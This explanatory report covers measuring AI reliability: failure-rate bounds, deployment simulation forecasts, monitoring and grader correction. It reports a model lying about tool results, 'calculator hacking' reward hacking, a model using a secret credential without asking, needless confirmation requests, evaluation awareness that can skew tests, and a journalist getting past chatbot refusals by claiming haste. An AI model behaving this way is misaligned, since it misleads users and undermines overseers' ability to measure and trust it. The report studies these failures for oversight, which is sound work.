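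The worst case depends on the claim as well as on the assessor's beliefs. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) derived the worst case for the chance that a system handles its next m demands without failing. The most pessimistic prior for that claim differs from the one for an upper bound on the failure rate. Zhao and colleagues warn that an assessor who uses the worst case for one claim to support another will be too optimistic.

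### What could justify the starting belief

A developer might point to a good track record. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method whose last n products all met their reliability target. For someone with no other knowledge, the probability that the next product will also meet it is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

Eight successes out of eight would give the 90% in the example above. But each success would have to be a car shown to be a hundred times safer than a human driver, and by the rule of three, showing that takes about 27.5 billion miles without a death. No developer has even one such car. The formula also treats the products as similar, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

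Zhao and colleagues suggest a more promising source. Many self-driving cars have a separate safety system that does something simple, such as stopping the car, and may not need machine learning. Engineers can verify it by conventional methods, then look up how often similar systems that passed similar checks turned out to have no dangerous faults, making some allowance for the quality of those records.

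Few records show how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complained that nobody was collecting this evidence. AI agents now write such proofs with little effort, which makes the missing statistics more valuable.

The refund shop can justify a strong prior against one kind of failure, because its price cap almost rules out a refund above the price of the order. Its only evidence that the agent pays the right customers is its tests and its record.

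A designer can also require less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite draft guidance for Britain's nuclear industry under which assessors could never assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands. Any further safety had to come from separate equipment. Littlewood and Strigini say they never proposed a general limit of about that size, though people often cite them for one. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence its assessors can gather.

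### Millions of conversations a day

Suppose a chatbot handles 10 million conversations a day. It reaches three million conversations in just over seven hours, and if none of them contains a failure, the rule of three bounds the failure rate at one in a million. Few safety engineers have had so much evidence so quickly. But the high volume also means more harm, since a service that fails once in a million conversations would still have ten failures a day. The bound holds only for failures that somebody notices, in one version of the system, under the same kind of use.

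A wrong refund usually produces a complaint, but a user who gets bad medical advice from a chatbot may never find out. If the operator notices only a fraction d of failures and has noticed none in n conversations, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate is about 3/(dn). When the operator notices one failure in 100, three million conversations with no noticed failures give a bound of one in 10,000. At 10 million conversations a day, that rate would mean up to 1,000 failures a day.

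Drug-safety specialists also have to deal with harms that were missed or never reported. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* recommends repeating a calculation with the number of observed cases multiplied by up to ten, to allow for under-reporting. Multiplying doesn't change a count of zero, so an operator who has seen no failures has to reduce the exposure used in the calculation instead. When a drug is reported to have had no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* says reviewers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that computers had become cheap enough for enormous simulated tests of software, and that the main doubt had moved to whether the test equipment and the failure detector could be trusted.

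A record without failures also applies only to the version that produced it. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that gets new software after driving its 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, all the old miles count. If the assessor is 99% confident, the new version needs about 19 million more miles. At 80% confidence it needs about 170 million, far more than the old version did, because the assessor's 90% belief that the car was a hundred times safer applied only to the old version. For common failures, the operator of a busy chatbot can avoid this problem by restarting the count after each update and waiting seven hours. For a failure that must happen less than once in ten billion conversations, a new count would take more than eight years.

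Even if the system never changes, the record covers only the conditions under which it was collected. For example, seven hours of conversations may come mostly from one part of the world at one time of day.

### Tasks that fail together

The calculations so far assume that tasks are independent, but in practice failures tend to cluster. Salako and Zhao (2022) describe several reasons in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. For example, difficult inputs often arrive one after another, as when a car drives into a storm, and one failure can leave the software in a bad state that causes the next.

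A record provides less evidence when its observations are clustered. Suppose the chatbot's three million conversations come in batches of 1,000 nearly identical requests sent by other companies' software, and every batch succeeds or fails as a whole. The operator then has only 3,000 independent observations, and the upper bound on the failure rate is one in 1,000 instead of one in a million.

Salako and Zhao calculated how an assessor's suspicion that test outcomes are correlated affects the upper bound on a system's failure rate. In one example, a system completes 100,000 tests without a failure. If the assessor is sure that the tests are independent, the 99% upper bound is 4.7 failures in 100,000. If the assessor allows a 0.35% probability that successes and failures cluster, the bound rises to one in ten.

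The worst case behind that jump is a system that fails on 10% of tasks in the long run, but whose successes and failures come in stretches so long that any test falls entirely within one. It has a 90% chance of a clean record, however long the test. A system that fails independently once in 100,000 tasks has only a 37% chance of passing 100,000 tests. A clean record on that many tests therefore slightly favors the bad system over the good one. With a million tests, the good system's chance falls to about one in 22,000, while the bad system's stays at 90%.

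A long record without failures can eventually lower an assessor's confidence, because it becomes easier to believe that the tests were too easy or that the failure detector was broken. A few failures can help, because they rule out the most extreme kind of clustering. Confidence also falls less if the system might have no faults at all, which is plausible for a few lines of code that cap a refund but not for a language model.

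Such results are deliberately pessimistic, and few real systems behave like the one in the worst case. Salako and Zhao also find situations in which assuming independence does little harm. But further failure-free results from the same tests won't rule out the pessimistic explanations, so an operator needs some other kind of evidence to do so.

### Records that don't say what went wrong

The last problem is that a record may lack detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that checks a self-driving car's planned movements and either allows them or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. A detailed record shows which kind of failure occurred, while a coarse one gives only the total number of failures.

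They applied conservative Bayesian inference to both records, which led to the same conclusion as long as there were no failures. The results differed once they calculated how many more clean decisions the monitor would need to regain 95% confidence after a first failure. In one case, with about 900 billion clean decisions before the failure, the detailed record gave a figure of about ten trillion, and the coarse record gave about a thousandth of that. Under weaker prior beliefs, no number of clean decisions was enough with the detailed record, but the coarse record still gave a finite number. Even a method designed to be cautious can therefore give dangerously optimistic results when the data lack detail.

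For example, suppose the shop trusts the refund agent partly because an identity check should make payments to strangers almost impossible. The log then shows one failure. If the agent refused a customer who deserved a refund, the shop has learned that the agent makes ordinary mistakes. If it paid a stranger, the identity check doesn't work, and the shop has lost one of its main reasons for trusting the agent. Someone who sees only the number of failures can't tell these cases apart and may mistake the second for the first.

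The reliability targets in the study are illustrative, and its largest gaps come from worst-case beliefs that other evidence might exclude. When a record is too coarse to show the type of each failure, Salako and Muhammad suggest calculating the conclusion for every combination of failure types the record allows and accepting the most pessimistic. Recording the type of failure when someone first examines the case usually takes less work.

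## Predicting live failure rates before release

Suppose the shop wants to move its refund agent to a newer model. The record of 4,000 requests comes from the old version, so the new one has no record yet. Before any customer uses the new version, the shop would like to estimate how often it will fail, and the obvious place to look is the model's test results.

### Why a test score isn't a failure rate

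Developers usually choose test prompts because they are hard. OpenAI says in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on that model, that it built its main safety benchmark around cases its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. For example, GPT-5.4 gave an unacceptable reply to OpenAI's hard prompts about graphic violence 16.9% of the time. In live use it did so about 14 times in 100,000 replies, a rate more than 1,000 times lower.

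Those figures come from Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, who also tried to convert test scores into live rates. For each kind of failure, they fitted a line through the results of three earlier models:

log(live rate) = α × log(test failure rate) + β

They then used the line to predict GPT-5.4's live rate from its test score. For help with non-violent crime, the failure rate on the hard prompts had dropped from 7.7% to zero, and the line predicted 0.7 failures per 100,000 replies. The live rate was 11.4, not far below the previous model's 13.2. For extremist content, all four models had a test failure rate of 0.0%, but their live rates ranged from 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000.

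A test set also covers only the problems that somebody has thought of. In late 2025, GPT-5.1 began to use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had looked something up, a habit that hardly anyone would have thought to test for before seeing it. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking. It is a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns behaviour that scores well in training without doing what the developer wanted.

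### Replaying old conversations

Deployment simulation, a method Williams and colleagues developed at OpenAI, replaces the test set with a sample of recent user conversations. Suppose a customer told the shop's old agent that a kettle had arrived broken, the agent asked for the order number, and the customer supplied it. The shop would keep those three messages, delete the rest, and have the new model write the next reply. It would do the same with thousands of other conversations, picking the stopping points at random so that common requests appear as often as they do in live use.

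An automated audit then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. The developer adds any new kinds to the list, finalises the grader's instructions, and uses the grader to measure the share of replies with each failure. That share is the forecast of the failure's live rate. If the developer releases the model, it runs the same grader on live conversations and compares the two rates. Keeping the grader unchanged makes the comparison fair, but the grader can make the same mistakes both times. The forecast is therefore strictly for the rate the grader will measure, which may differ from the true rate.

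Williams and colleagues applied the method to four releases of the reasoning models in ChatGPT, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Software first removed identifying details. They left out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the rates describe only part of OpenAI's traffic. They tracked 20 kinds of failure. Eleven involve forbidden or harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the others involve dishonesty, such as lying about what a tool returned.

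The team made its forecasts for the older models retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, it publicly registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulator and registered revised forecasts on April 20, one day before anyone on the team looked at the live results. The team scored the revised forecasts, which it finished after the release but without knowing the results.

### How good the forecasts were

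A developer deciding whether to release a model mainly wants to know which problems will get worse. Williams and colleagues could compare the simulation with OpenAI's hard prompts for nine kinds of forbidden content across three successive model changes. The live rate changed at least 1.5-fold in 13 of these 27 comparisons. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the hard prompts in seven (54%). Three of the hard prompts' six misses were on extremism, where their score never changed. The gap was narrower over all 27 comparisons, with the simulation correct in 20 and the hard prompts in 16.

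The simulation also forecasts the failure rate itself. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 and worst errors of roughly a factor of ten. For a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would therefore be 15 or 6.7. The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 replies.

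| Failure | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking and lying about tools both tripled. The simulation predicted the increase in lying almost exactly, but it predicted that calculator hacking would nearly disappear. That forecast was 21 times too low, and a developer relying on it would have thought calculator hacking was almost solved.

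The simplest alternative is to forecast no change in failure rates. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than this forecast in only 11 of the 20 categories, and its average score across all 20 was slightly worse. It was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold and in three of the nine whose rate changed less. Splitting the categories this way favors the simulation, because nobody knows before release which rates will change, and a no-change forecast is bound to be off by at least 1.5-fold in the first group. But a no-change forecast can never warn of a change, so the simulation seems more useful for warning of changes than for replacing last month's figures.

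The simulation did better against the team's forecasts based on hard prompts, coming closer to the live rates in six of nine categories. But after seeing the live results, the team found two mistakes in the figures for the rival forecasts, both of which had favoured the simulation. With these corrected, the simulation's advantage over hard prompts is only just statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and Williams and colleagues say that it shouldn't count as confirmation.

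To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own live conversations. A perfect simulator would reproduce the live rates, so any gap must come from the simulator. They also compared GPT-5.4's replies to its own users with its replies to GPT-5.2's users, to isolate the effect of changes in what people ask. The simulator caused most of the largest errors, including the one on calculator hacking. Without its faults, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that their simulations ran the model through different software from the live service, and they have since fixed this. Another round of forecasts is needed to show whether the large errors are gone.

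Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that the audit can discover new problems. When the team ran the audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, it found this behaviour, and it would have done so before the real release. The team knows of no other new kind of misbehaviour in ChatGPT over those months, and this one was fairly common. It is therefore still largely unknown how well the audit can find rarer kinds.

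### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its measured failure rate will be too low. The measured rate can also be too high, because a model that thinks its surroundings are fake may take risks it would otherwise avoid. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that evaluation awareness had already influenced the results of behavioural tests of alignment (whether a model pursues what its developers intend).

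To measure GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested, Williams and colleagues gave a separate copy of the model complete conversations and asked whether each came from live use or a test. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of conventional test runs as tests, compared with 5.4% of live conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. Many of the live conversations it mislabelled as tests came from people trying out the model or doing homework.

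Metagaming is any thinking by a model about how someone will grade or oversee it. It turned up in GPT-5.2's reasoning, the text the model writes before it answers, in 0.12% of live conversations and in 62% to 76% of runs in alignment tests. The replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of live use on every measure.

Later models notice more often that they are being tested. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* described a rise in this awareness from 2% to 20.6% between early and late stages of a single training run. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra voiced such awareness in 41.1% of samples, and in 50.6% when it reasoned for longest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were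 not substantial evidence either way.

Newer models recognize replayed conversations as tests more often than GPT-5.2 did. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its employees had given Codex, its coding agent. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original traffic. Several models had produced that traffic, so part of the difference may come from the models rather than the replay.

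A simple calculation gives some idea of the damage. Suppose a model never misbehaves in the share a of replayed tasks where it suspects a test, and behaves normally in the rest. Then

live failure rate = measured failure rate / (1 − a)

If *a* is 9.6%, the live rate would be about 11% higher than the measured one, a small difference compared with a typical forecasting error. For a conventional test that the model nearly always recognises, *a* is close to 1, so a good score is compatible with almost any live rate. The calculation underestimates the live rate if models suspect a test mainly when they have a tempting chance to misbehave, because those are the tasks that produce failures.

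OpenAI also checked whether voiced suspicion explained GPT-6 Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol in the replay. Its monitor found 73 serious violations by GPT-5.6 Sol, such as using a secret credential without asking, and 34 by GPT-6 Astra, a drop of 53%. The drop was about 57% among tasks where neither model had voiced any suspicion, so voiced suspicion doesn't explain the improvement. However, a model can be suspicious without writing it down. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra controls the content of its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, so the absence of voiced suspicion is weaker evidence that it had none.

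### What a replay leaves out

In a replay, the customer's messages are replies to the old agent, so if the shop's new agent starts asking for a photograph of the damage, the recordings contain no answers to that request. Williams and colleagues simulate only one reply per conversation, and say that simulating more didn't noticeably improve their estimates in early experiments. Simulating more replies might matter more for an agent whose worst mistakes come late in a long exchange.

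People also change what they ask for once a model can do more. None of the four ChatGPT releases brought a dramatic change of that kind, and Williams and colleagues caution against assuming that the method would still work after one. If the shop let its agent handle exchanges as well as refunds, it would have no old conversations about exchanges to replay. Use also drifts while the model stays the same. In the median category, the failure rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, though OpenAI's changes to its instructions for the model may explain some of that. Recent conversations are therefore probably better to replay than a long archive.

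Tool use is harder still to simulate, because an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each result depends on the state of files and services at that moment. Running an unreleased agent on the real systems would risk the harm that the developer wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 Codex tasks from OpenAI's employees, and had a judge model pick which of two runs was real. When the simulating model had no extra information, the judge picked the simulated run only 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the simulating model could consult the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

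The judge and the simulating model were both GPT-5.4, so a better judge might still tell the runs apart. In the later replay for GPT-6 Astra, the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time. Errors can reveal a simulation, but they also happen in real use, and failing tools make models suspect a test in both settings, according to a reply under the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The refund shop has an easier job than OpenAI because it needs only a copy of its orders and a payment tool that sends no money.

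Replaying conversations can miss very rare failures, just as a record without failures can't rule them out. OpenAI puts the detection limit at about one failure in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could replay risky conversations more often than they occur in live use, then adjust the estimate to account for the oversampling. Until then, hard prompts and deliberate attacks remain the better way to look for rare disasters, though they can't show how often one will happen.

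### Forecasts from public conversations

Outsiders can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can replay WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users agreed to publication in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with three GPT-5-series models, the predicted failure rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. Predictions based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would have the lower live rate of a given failure 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

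In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that the public version even reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to that in live use. The old conversations contained no calculator hacking, so the behavior must have come from the model. But about two thirds of the conversations they sampled had no more than two user messages, and about 3% were a single greeting.

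Such material is a poor basis for predicting agents' failures. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger for the six kinds of failure most relevant to agents than for the rest. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of a factor of 3.6 across eight kinds of misconduct, which include all six, so the finding that errors are larger for these six is more reliable than the figure itself. Outsiders also usually can't read a model's reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but errors roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where the grader needs to know what the model believed.

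Sheahan and Carroll also gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. The resulting ranking agreed closely with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented conversations, on the 11 models that appear in both. They admit that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models, though replacing it with another OpenAI model barely changed the order. This method ranks the models, but nobody has compared the other companies' results with their live failure rates, which each company would have to do with its own traffic.

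## Collecting and judging evidence from live use

Once the new refund agent is serving customers, the shop can start measuring its failure rate instead of forecasting it. A live service produces plenty of data, but measuring the failure rate requires a few particular facts about each request, and someone has to judge which requests went wrong.

### What to record

The shop needs a record of every request, including those that went well. The record for a broken kettle might look like this.

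| What to record | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Model, prompt, policy and tools as of 3 November | Keeping each version's results separate |
| Task type | Damaged item, in English, paid by card | Noticing when the mix of requests changes |
| Exposure | One request, six tool calls | Dividing failures by the amount of use |
| Actions | Found the order, read the policy, proposed €35 | Finding bad conduct behind a good result |
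| Human corrections | An employee reduced the refund to €30 | Counting mistakes that people caught |
| Outcome | Customer received €30, no dispute in 30 days | Deciding whether the request failed |
| Severity | Minor, €5 at risk | Keeping small errors apart from serious ones |

Task type is easy to leave out, but a change in the mix of requests can change the overall failure rate even when the agent stays the same. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed 250,000 conversations with its chatbot Claude from a single week and found that about 0.51% of US conversations concerned elections or voting. *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), also from Anthropic, reports that the share was above 5% on Election Day. Suppose a chatbot gets 10% of election questions wrong and 1% of everything else. If elections go from 0.51% to 5% of its conversations, its overall failure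 rate rises from 1.05% to 1.45%, although it has become no worse at either kind of question.

### Near misses and incident reports

Near misses, such as the €35 refund that the employee reduced, show which protections catch errors. But the number of near misses found also depends on how many cases people check.

Suppose employees check 500 of 4,000 refund decisions, chosen at random, and correct four of them. The agent's failure rate before correction is about 0.8%, so the 3,500 unchecked decisions probably include about 28 wrong ones, though with only four corrections the number could be anywhere from about 8 to 70. If the employees later check only 250 decisions, they should expect about two corrections, and a manager who sees the drop from four may wrongly conclude that the agent has improved. The shop therefore also has to log the checks that found nothing.

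Published incident reports usually omit the total number of uses, which is needed to calculate a failure rate. Pan and colleagues mention Air Canada's chatbot, which gave inaccurate information about bereavement fares. The case shows that a live chatbot can fail this way, but not how many fare questions it had answered correctly. Pan and colleagues therefore use incident reports to classify the causes of failures, not to calculate failure rates.

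Complaints have a similar problem, even when a company knows how busy it has been. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews. Leaving out random variation, their model of complaints is

complaints = interviews × failure rate × share of failures that lead to a complaint

Support tickets about interviews changed little between May and September 2026, but the number of interviews roughly doubled. Tickets per interview fell by about 7% a month, which the ticket count alone doesn't show. That fall is evidence of a better agent only if candidates who had a bad interview remained equally likely to complain. Zhang and Esposito suspect that newer candidates, who less often had a colleague at the firm, were readier to complain. If so, the agent improved more than the fall in tickets per interview suggests.

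### Six kinds of monitoring

The shop's records mostly concern whether its agent handles refunds correctly. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-4), covers monitoring more broadly. It draws on a review of 87 papers and on three workshops attended by about 200 outside experts and by specialists from more than ten federal agencies. The report sorts monitoring into six kinds, each with its own difficulties.

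| Kind | What it checks | One difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Correct answers to compare with are late, costly or missing |
| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent | Logs are scattered across separate systems |
| Human factors | Whether people get clear, high-quality results | Mostly unhappy users respond to surveys |
| Security | Whether the system resists attack and misuse | A model may behave differently when monitored |
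| Compliance | Whether it follows laws and other rules | Many organisations don't track breaches of their terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether its wider effects are good | Harm spread over thousands of people may be invisible in any one case |

Some difficulties affect all six kinds. Practitioners lack agreed standards for what to measure, and companies have little incentive to share what they find. Workshop participants complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, and each public incident database uses its own criteria. A rise in reported incidents could therefore come from more failures, more use or more news coverage.

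Information is also split between companies. The shop knows what it refunded, the model's developer knows which updates it has made, and the payment company may be the first to hear of a dispute. Joining these records would require a common request number and permission to share them. Privacy limits how much the companies can share, because timestamps and request details can identify a customer even without a name.

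Rao and colleagues collected practitioners' views and published findings, so they can't say how common each problem is or which remedies work. They note that human factors took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which may mean researchers have neglected the subject. They leave open how to combine automated monitoring with human review, which any operator with too many cases to read has to decide.

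### Choosing which cases to review

Two employees can read 4,000 refund requests, but 10 million conversations a day are too many for people to read, so operators use filters, which may be simple rules or cheap models, to flag suspicious cases. If failures occur once in 10,000 tasks, and a filter flags 1% of all tasks and catches 80% of the failures, a million tasks would divide as follows.

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
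|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Failures | 80 | 20 |
| Failure rate | 0.8% | 0.002% |
| Expected failures in 1,000 reviewed cases | 8 | 0.02 |

A review of 2,000 tasks drawn at random from the whole million would most likely find no failures, while a review of 1,000 from each group should find about eight. The second method is called stratified sampling. The operator samples each group separately, then weights its results by its share of the traffic.

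overall rate = (share flagged × rate among flagged) + (share unflagged × rate among unflagged)

Without the weights, eight failures in 2,000 reviewed cases would look like a failure rate of 0.4%, which is 40 times the true rate. The operator therefore has to record how each case came to be reviewed.

With eight failures in 1,000 flagged cases, the operator can be fairly confident that the whole flagged group contains between about 35 and 157 failures. The 1,000 sampled unflagged cases will probably contain none, in which case the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate among all unflagged cases. For a group of 990,000, that bound allows up to about 3,000 failures, although the true number is 20. Almost all the uncertainty is about how many failures the filter misses, and reading more flagged cases won't reduce it.

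To show that the filter misses no more failures than it catches, the operator would need to check about 37,000 unflagged cases and find no failures. Even with a filter this good, a sample of that size has slightly less than an even chance of containing no failures. With less work, the operator could plant 100 known failures in the traffic and count how many the filter flags. If it flags 80, its catch rate is probably between 71% and 87%, which would put the total number of real failures close to 100. That estimate holds only if the real failures resemble the planted ones, and the failures nobody has thought of are the most likely to get past a filter.

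### Correcting for an imperfect grader

The sampling example assumes that reviewers judge every case correctly. In practice, graders miss some failures and raise false alarms about acceptable cases. A grader's sensitivity is the share of real failures it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable cases it passes. The rate it reports mixes correct flags with false alarms:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

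Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the shop has a model grade its 4,000 requests. The grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%, and it flags 3% of the requests. The true failure rate is then 0.01/0.78, or about 1.3%. Of the 120 flagged requests, about 41 are real failures and 79 are false alarms, and the grader has missed another ten failures.

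The result depends heavily on the specificity. At 97%, false alarms account for every flag and the true rate is zero, while at 99% the true rate is about 2.5%. A change of one percentage point, down or up, therefore moves the estimate to no failures or to about 100. Sensitivity matters much less here, since the true rate would be 1.5% at a sensitivity of 70% and 1.1% at 90%.

To measure the specificity to within one percentage point, the shop would have to run the grader on about 750 requests that people had already found acceptable. Narrowing the estimate of the true rate to between 1.0% and 1.5% would take about 19,000, even ignoring chance variation in the 3%. Having employees reread the 120 flagged requests and throw out the false alarms is usually less work, and it leaves only the missed failures to estimate.

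When failures are rare, the rereading is unavoidable. If one task in 10,000 fails, a grader with these error rates raises about 250 false alarms for every failure it catches. The formula can also give a negative failure rate if the grader flags fewer cases than the number of false alarms expected. Unless this happens by chance, the grader performs differently on live cases than on the cases used to test it.

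### When the graders change

The correction also assumes that the grader's standards stay the same, which is unlikely when people join or leave a review team. Zara, the agent in Zhang and Esposito's study, interviews job applicants by voice and video for the recruitment firm micro1, which runs tens of thousands of such interviews a week. Between March and August 2026, three reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches. Their checklist covered nine aspects of an interview, such as delays, interruptions and frozen video, and the researchers averaged the nine scores into an index.

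One reviewer scored part of every batch and worked alone until late May, when a stricter colleague joined and began scoring roughly half of each batch. The raw average score rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month over the five months, so the firm could easily have concluded that its engineers were making no progress.

Both reviewers judged the same agent within each batch, so if neither was given harder interviews, any consistent gap between their scores had to come from the reviewers. The new reviewer's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower. After adjusting for this gap and smoothing out noise, Zhang and Esposito found that the index rose by 0.53 standard deviations from March to August. The original reviewer's scores, which need no adjustment, also rose steadily.

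A single adjustment for strictness would not have worked for every aspect, because the newcomer was much harsher about delays, where a reviewer has to decide how long is too long, but the two nearly agreed on whether the video had frozen. The newcomer also flagged fewer critical failures, such as lost data. Zhang and Esposito recommend having at least one reviewer on every batch and giving some of each batch to two people. They treat a new version of a model grader as a new reviewer, so an operator should have the old and new versions grade the same cases for a while before switching.

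The index also did not show a serious problem. It rose after an April update, but the estimated share of interviews with a critical failure climbed from 2.8% in late March to 6.3% in early May, before falling to 2.5% by August. Some of these failures may have been in the recordings instead of the interviews, because a candidate who reconnected could trigger a second recording that overwrote the first. In tests of unreleased versions, the average overall impression fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10 while the checklist scores hardly changed. The checklist did not cover whatever had gone wrong, which is a good reason to ask reviewers for an overall judgement too.

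The study can't show that reviewing the interviews made the agent better. The firm evaluated Zara throughout, so there is no period or group without evaluation to compare. None of the recorded code changes cites a reviewer's finding, and the changes did not cluster after reviewers submitted their scores, although with only 27 groups of changes this test would often miss a real link. The mix of applicants also changed. Software jobs rose from 17% to 27% of interviews during the spring, and the recordings weren't labeled by job, so nobody could check whether this affected the scores. Interview-related support tickets fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical problems, which supports the finding of an improvement but not any particular explanation for it. Zhang and Esposito say that to identify the cause, a firm would have to record which finding led to each change and deliberately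 vary how intensively it evaluates.

Their results also give a rough idea of how quickly such evidence goes out of date. The agent's scores changed about as much between recorded updates as across them. After about five weeks without a new batch (plausible range one to 21 weeks), the firm could no longer have told whether a change as large as the one around its biggest update had occurred. A firm that wants earlier warning needs alarms designed to detect change.

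### Testing the service people actually use

Even careful grading gives the wrong answer about a service if the test reaches a different configuration from the one people use. In *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026), the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good describes a test of seven chatbots and AI search products that it commissioned before the US midterm elections of November 2026. The researchers took common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and asked them word for word. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. On these questions Claude was wrong or outdated about one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. In Spanish, 32% of the answers were refusals, errors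 or blanks, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

McQue (2026) covered the test for the broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* and obtained a reply from Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the exchange. Anthropic said that the researchers had done part of their work through an API, an interface for software developers, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit answered that it had checked Claude's responses through both the API and the website and found them comparable.

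Anthropic's objection is reasonable, because a consumer chatbot is more than its model. For example, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes how the company gave ChatGPT voting information compiled with state and local officials, which a test of the underlying model alone could miss. The same problem arose in January 2024, when about 50 election officials, researchers and other specialists tested five models through developer interfaces and rated half of the answers inaccurate. They acknowledged in a Las Vegas Sun article that these interfaces don't always give the same answers as the chatbots' websites.

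But the possibility that safeguards were inactive doesn't show that the website did better, and "comparable" is hard to interpret without the number of questions and errors. Putting the same questions to both versions on the same days, and having the same people grade the answers, could show whether the website did better. With errors this common, about 300 answers from each version would give an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the error rate from 33% to 23%. Even if the website did better, the API results would still matter because other companies build products on the API. Anthropic also said that it had recently changed Claude's default instructions on its website to improve its handling of requests for voting advice, so a test of the website would also need a date and a version.

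NPR tested whether five chatbots would recommend candidates. All five refused at first, but four produced lists after two or three prompts. NPR got past most of the refusals by saying the user was in a hurry. An evaluation that graded only the first reply would have counted all five as successes. OpenAI objected that NPR had set out to provoke this behaviour and that few voters use ChatGPT that way. Anthropic reported that users asked whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude.

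NPR's test shows that the refusals can fail, and Anthropic's figure shows how often the question comes up. Measuring the failure rate in live use would require reviewing real conversations in which people asked the question. At a rate of 0.01%, a sample of 250,000 US conversations would contain about 25 such conversations. Even if Claude had handled all 25 well, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 11%.

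## Detecting that reliability has changed

Suppose the refund agent's failure rate settles at 1%, and the shop wants to find out quickly if it rises. The shop can't rely only on announcements of new models, because a system's inputs or behaviour can change while the model keeps the same name. Engineers call such changes drift.

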